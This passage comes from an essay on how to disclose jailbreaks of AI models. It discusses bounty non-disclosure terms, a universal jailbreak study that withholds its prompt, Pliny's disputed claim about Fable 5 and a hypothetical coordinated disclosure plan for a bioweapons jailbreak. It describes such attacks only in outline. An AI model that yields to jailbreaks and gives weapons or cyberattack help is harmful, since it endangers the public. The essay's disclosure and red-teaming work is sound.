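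The agreements give the companies much more freedom than they give the finders. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not publish a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it, but Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. The terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked Barton-Cooper and Gleave why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some finders sign for the money, or for access to a model that Anthropic provides free for testing.

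Neither company's public terms include an exception for telling a government or another developer. The signed agreement might contain one, so a participant should read it and ask the company for written permission. US trade secret law protects someone who confidentially tells officials about a suspected violation of the law, but a jailbreak by itself usually isn't a violation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to make exceptions for governments and affected developers. These exceptions would do the companies little harm, since the recipients could also keep the details confidential.

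People outside the biology bounties have more options than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest when they write that a researcher who isn't accepted, or won't sign, has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page included a public form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, although the page did not promise a reply or explain what the finder could publish afterwards. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty.

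Anthropic's general bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but gives an email address for reporting them. Under the May 2026 terms, Anthropic asks participants not to tell third parties about a flaw, or even that it exists, without its written permission. Read literally, "third parties" includes governments. The same terms let researchers report similar flaws to other organisations. It is unclear whether these rules apply to jailbreaks sent to the email address, so a finder should ask before relying on them.

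Google's argument that fixes take long-term work may be a good reason not to promise a quick fix or a bounty, but it isn't a reason to refuse detailed reports, which would help with that work.

Because of these exclusions, someone who finds a jailbreak in a Google, Meta or SpaceXAI model has signed no bounty agreement and is freer to publish than someone who cooperated with Anthropic or OpenAI. Those three companies' terms of use may still forbid the testing, and a bounty's promise not to sue may not cover the person who did it.

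Some general reporting systems are more open. Longpre and colleagues found that nine of the 12 they surveyed allow public disclosure, though one of the nine, Google's, excludes forbidden content. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Publishing results without the prompt

In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper turned a prompt from an AI safety project into a universal jailbreak in two to three hours. The original prompt generated examples of AI systems misbehaving, which researchers needed to train monitors. Nobody had intended it as an attack, and Barton-Cooper had planned to publish the code.

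Barton-Cooper began contacting developers that month and published the results at least ten months later. The publication named 23 models from seven companies and gave the jailbreak's success rate on each, measured with 179 prohibited prompts about weapons and cyberattacks. The jailbreak succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models and never on three recent Claude models.

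The full prompt stayed private, though affected developers and government institutes could ask for it. Barton-Cooper named the broad types of technique, all of which were already in published research, but did not explain how to combine them. Barton-Cooper also tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing one at a time, and published the results identifying the parts only by number. Readers could learn that one part was essential for several models and another made almost no difference, without learning what either one was.

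Withholding the prompt makes the results harder to check, because outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without it. An AI model graded the answers. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, also reviewed some of the biology answers and found that some were incomplete or wrong but that they still contained extensive detail someone could act on. This review is better evidence than the automated grades, though it covers only two companies' models.

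FAR.AI's leaderboard provides another check because it used different attacks. Its results were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude, but FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 in every domain, whereas Barton-Cooper's prompt got only one harmful answer from it. A model that resists one published jailbreak may be vulnerable to others, so results for a single prompt are not a reliable general ranking.

Naming the vulnerable models was the riskiest part of the publication because it showed attackers where to look, but it was still a reasonable choice. Although some developers had fixed the problem, others had kept releasing models without addressing it, and their customers had no other way to find out. Secrecy would also have offered less protection than it seemed to, because another person had independently developed and posted a similar jailbreak.

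### Claims posted without coordination

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny described the general method and claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and a supposed copy of the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. Anthropic denied that the post demonstrated a jailbreak of its safeguards.

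The public evidence could not settle the disagreement. A screenshot does not show how often a method works or whether the answer goes beyond what the developer allows. In this case, the answer might not even have come from Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 usually handles requests that Fable 5's cyber classifiers flag. The system prompt is not evidence of a dangerous failure, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not consider revealing one a cybersecurity risk.

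Pliny's post gave attackers a hint about the method without giving other readers enough to judge the result. Pliny could have sent the prompts and complete outputs to a neutral tester and published only the tester's conclusion. But few finders have easy access to such a tester, and posting on X is quick and brings attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that restrictive agreements make this worse by leaving finders to choose between staying silent indefinitely and publishing on their own.

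### The Amazon paper

Amazon's paper on Fable 5 was not public during the June dispute. Moussouris wrote in her post for Luta Security that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Other experts could agree or disagree with her about export controls, but they could not check her reading of the experiment.

The paper may have contained some of the evidence they needed. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave their requests to Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5, but her account does not include the results. Results for each model could have helped show whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything that an older model did not.

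Anthropic described the technique in general terms on the day it took Fable 5 offline, and Moussouris then published the wording of the key request, which Fortune (2026) reported on June 15. Attackers could read about the method while outside experts still lacked the data to judge its severity. The immediate risk was low because the model was offline, and Anthropic had trained a new classifier by the time the model returned.

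Amazon could have published a short summary of its findings at little extra risk, since its examples used known or planted flaws. The summary could have given the number of tasks and each model's success rate before and after the researchers reworded the request. Outsiders could then have tested Anthropic's claim that the finding was minor and David Sacks's claim that it was serious. Amazon may have had commercial or legal reasons to stay silent, and officials may have asked it to.

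It is unclear whether Amazon has since released the paper. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a statement by Amy Herzog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, refers readers to Anthropic's post announcing Fable 5's return. That post describes Amazon's experiment, but Anthropic is also the company whose safeguards Amazon had tested.

### A jailbreak that affects three developers

Suppose a university researcher finds a universal jailbreak on February 1, 2027. It gets detailed answers to at least 15 of 20 prohibited questions about biological weapons from each of three hosted models, made by the invented companies Alder, Birch and Cedar. There is no sign that anyone else has found it.

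The researcher first has to decide whether to apply for Birch's $50,000 bounty. Its non-disclosure agreement would require Birch's consent before the researcher could tell Alder, Cedar or a government. The researcher asks for an exception. Birch refuses, so the researcher reports the jailbreak outside the bounty programme, giving up the reward but remaining free to warn everyone affected.

| Date | What happens | What the researcher does |
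|---|---|---|
| February 2 | The researcher has confirmed the result | Sends the same first notice to CAISI and all three developers, asks CERT/CC to coordinate, and proposes a 90-day embargo ending on May 3 |
| February 4 | Alder, Birch and CAISI reply, but Cedar sends only an automated message | Sends the prompt and outputs through encrypted channels to those who replied |
| February 9 | Cedar has still not answered | Asks CERT/CC and CAISI to try their own contacts at Cedar |
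| February 16 | Cedar has been silent for two weeks | Alerts the EU AI Office, because Cedar sells its model in Europe |
| February 18 | Alder blocks the jailbreak | Tries 40 variants, none of which works |
| March 4 | Birch blocks the original prompt | Finds that 9 of 40 variants still work and tells Birch |
| March 26 | Birch strengthens its safeguards | Finds that 1 of 40 new variants works and tells Birch |
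| April 19 | The jailbreak still works on Cedar's model | Sends a draft summary to the developers and CAISI, with two weeks to correct errors |
| May 3 | The embargo ends | Publishes the summary |

CAISI receives the report on the first day because the jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. After Cedar fails to respond, the EU AI Office is a useful second recipient because, unlike CAISI, it can require Cedar to act.

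The researcher should present May 3 as a proposed date and not attach demands to it. Anthropic's general bug bounty, for example, includes a promise not to take legal action, but it applies only to unconditional reports made without threats. A researcher who offers to stay quiet in return for payment could lose that protection, and the offer might amount to extortion.

Cedar's silence justifies disclosing that its safeguards failed, but not publishing the prompt. The people most at risk from the prompt are members of the public who had no part in Cedar's decision. Cedar's customers need to know about the failure, and a developer that could extend an embargo by ignoring messages would have no reason to answer them.

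The hardest choice is whether to name Cedar. Omitting only Cedar's name would not hide it for long if the summary said that three companies were affected and named Alder and Birch. The researcher could omit all three names, but then customers could not act on the warning. Attackers would learn from Cedar's name that its model is vulnerable, and a description of the technique would help them exploit it, so the researcher names Cedar but withholds the technique.

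The final summary reads:

> On February 1, 2027, I found a universal jailbreak that worked on the latest models from Alder, Birch and Cedar. Each model gave detailed answers to at least 15 of 20 prohibited questions about biological weapons. Two outside biologists judged that some answers could help a person with basic laboratory training, though others contained serious errors. I told all three developers and CAISI on February 2. Alder blocked the jailbreak on February 18, and none of the 40 variants I then tried worked. Birch strengthened its safeguards on March 26, but one of 40 variants worked afterward. Cedar has not replied to me, and the original jailbreak still worked on its model on April 30. I don't know of any attackers who have used the jailbreak. I am withholding the prompt, the outputs and the type of technique because Cedar's model remains vulnerable. Government testers and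 affected developers can ask me for the full report. On August 2, I will review what else I can publish.

Readers can learn from this summary how serious the jailbreak is and how each company responded, but not how to repeat it. They also cannot check the numbers, so CAISI could help by publicly confirming that it reproduced the result, without adding detail.

The researcher should change the plan if circumstances change. If someone posts the prompt online in March, the embargo loses most of its purpose. The researcher should then tell the developers and CAISI immediately and publish a short warning that doesn't link to the post. If Cedar finally replies on April 30 and shows that it is testing a fix, one extension of up to 30 days would be reasonable, with the new date in writing.
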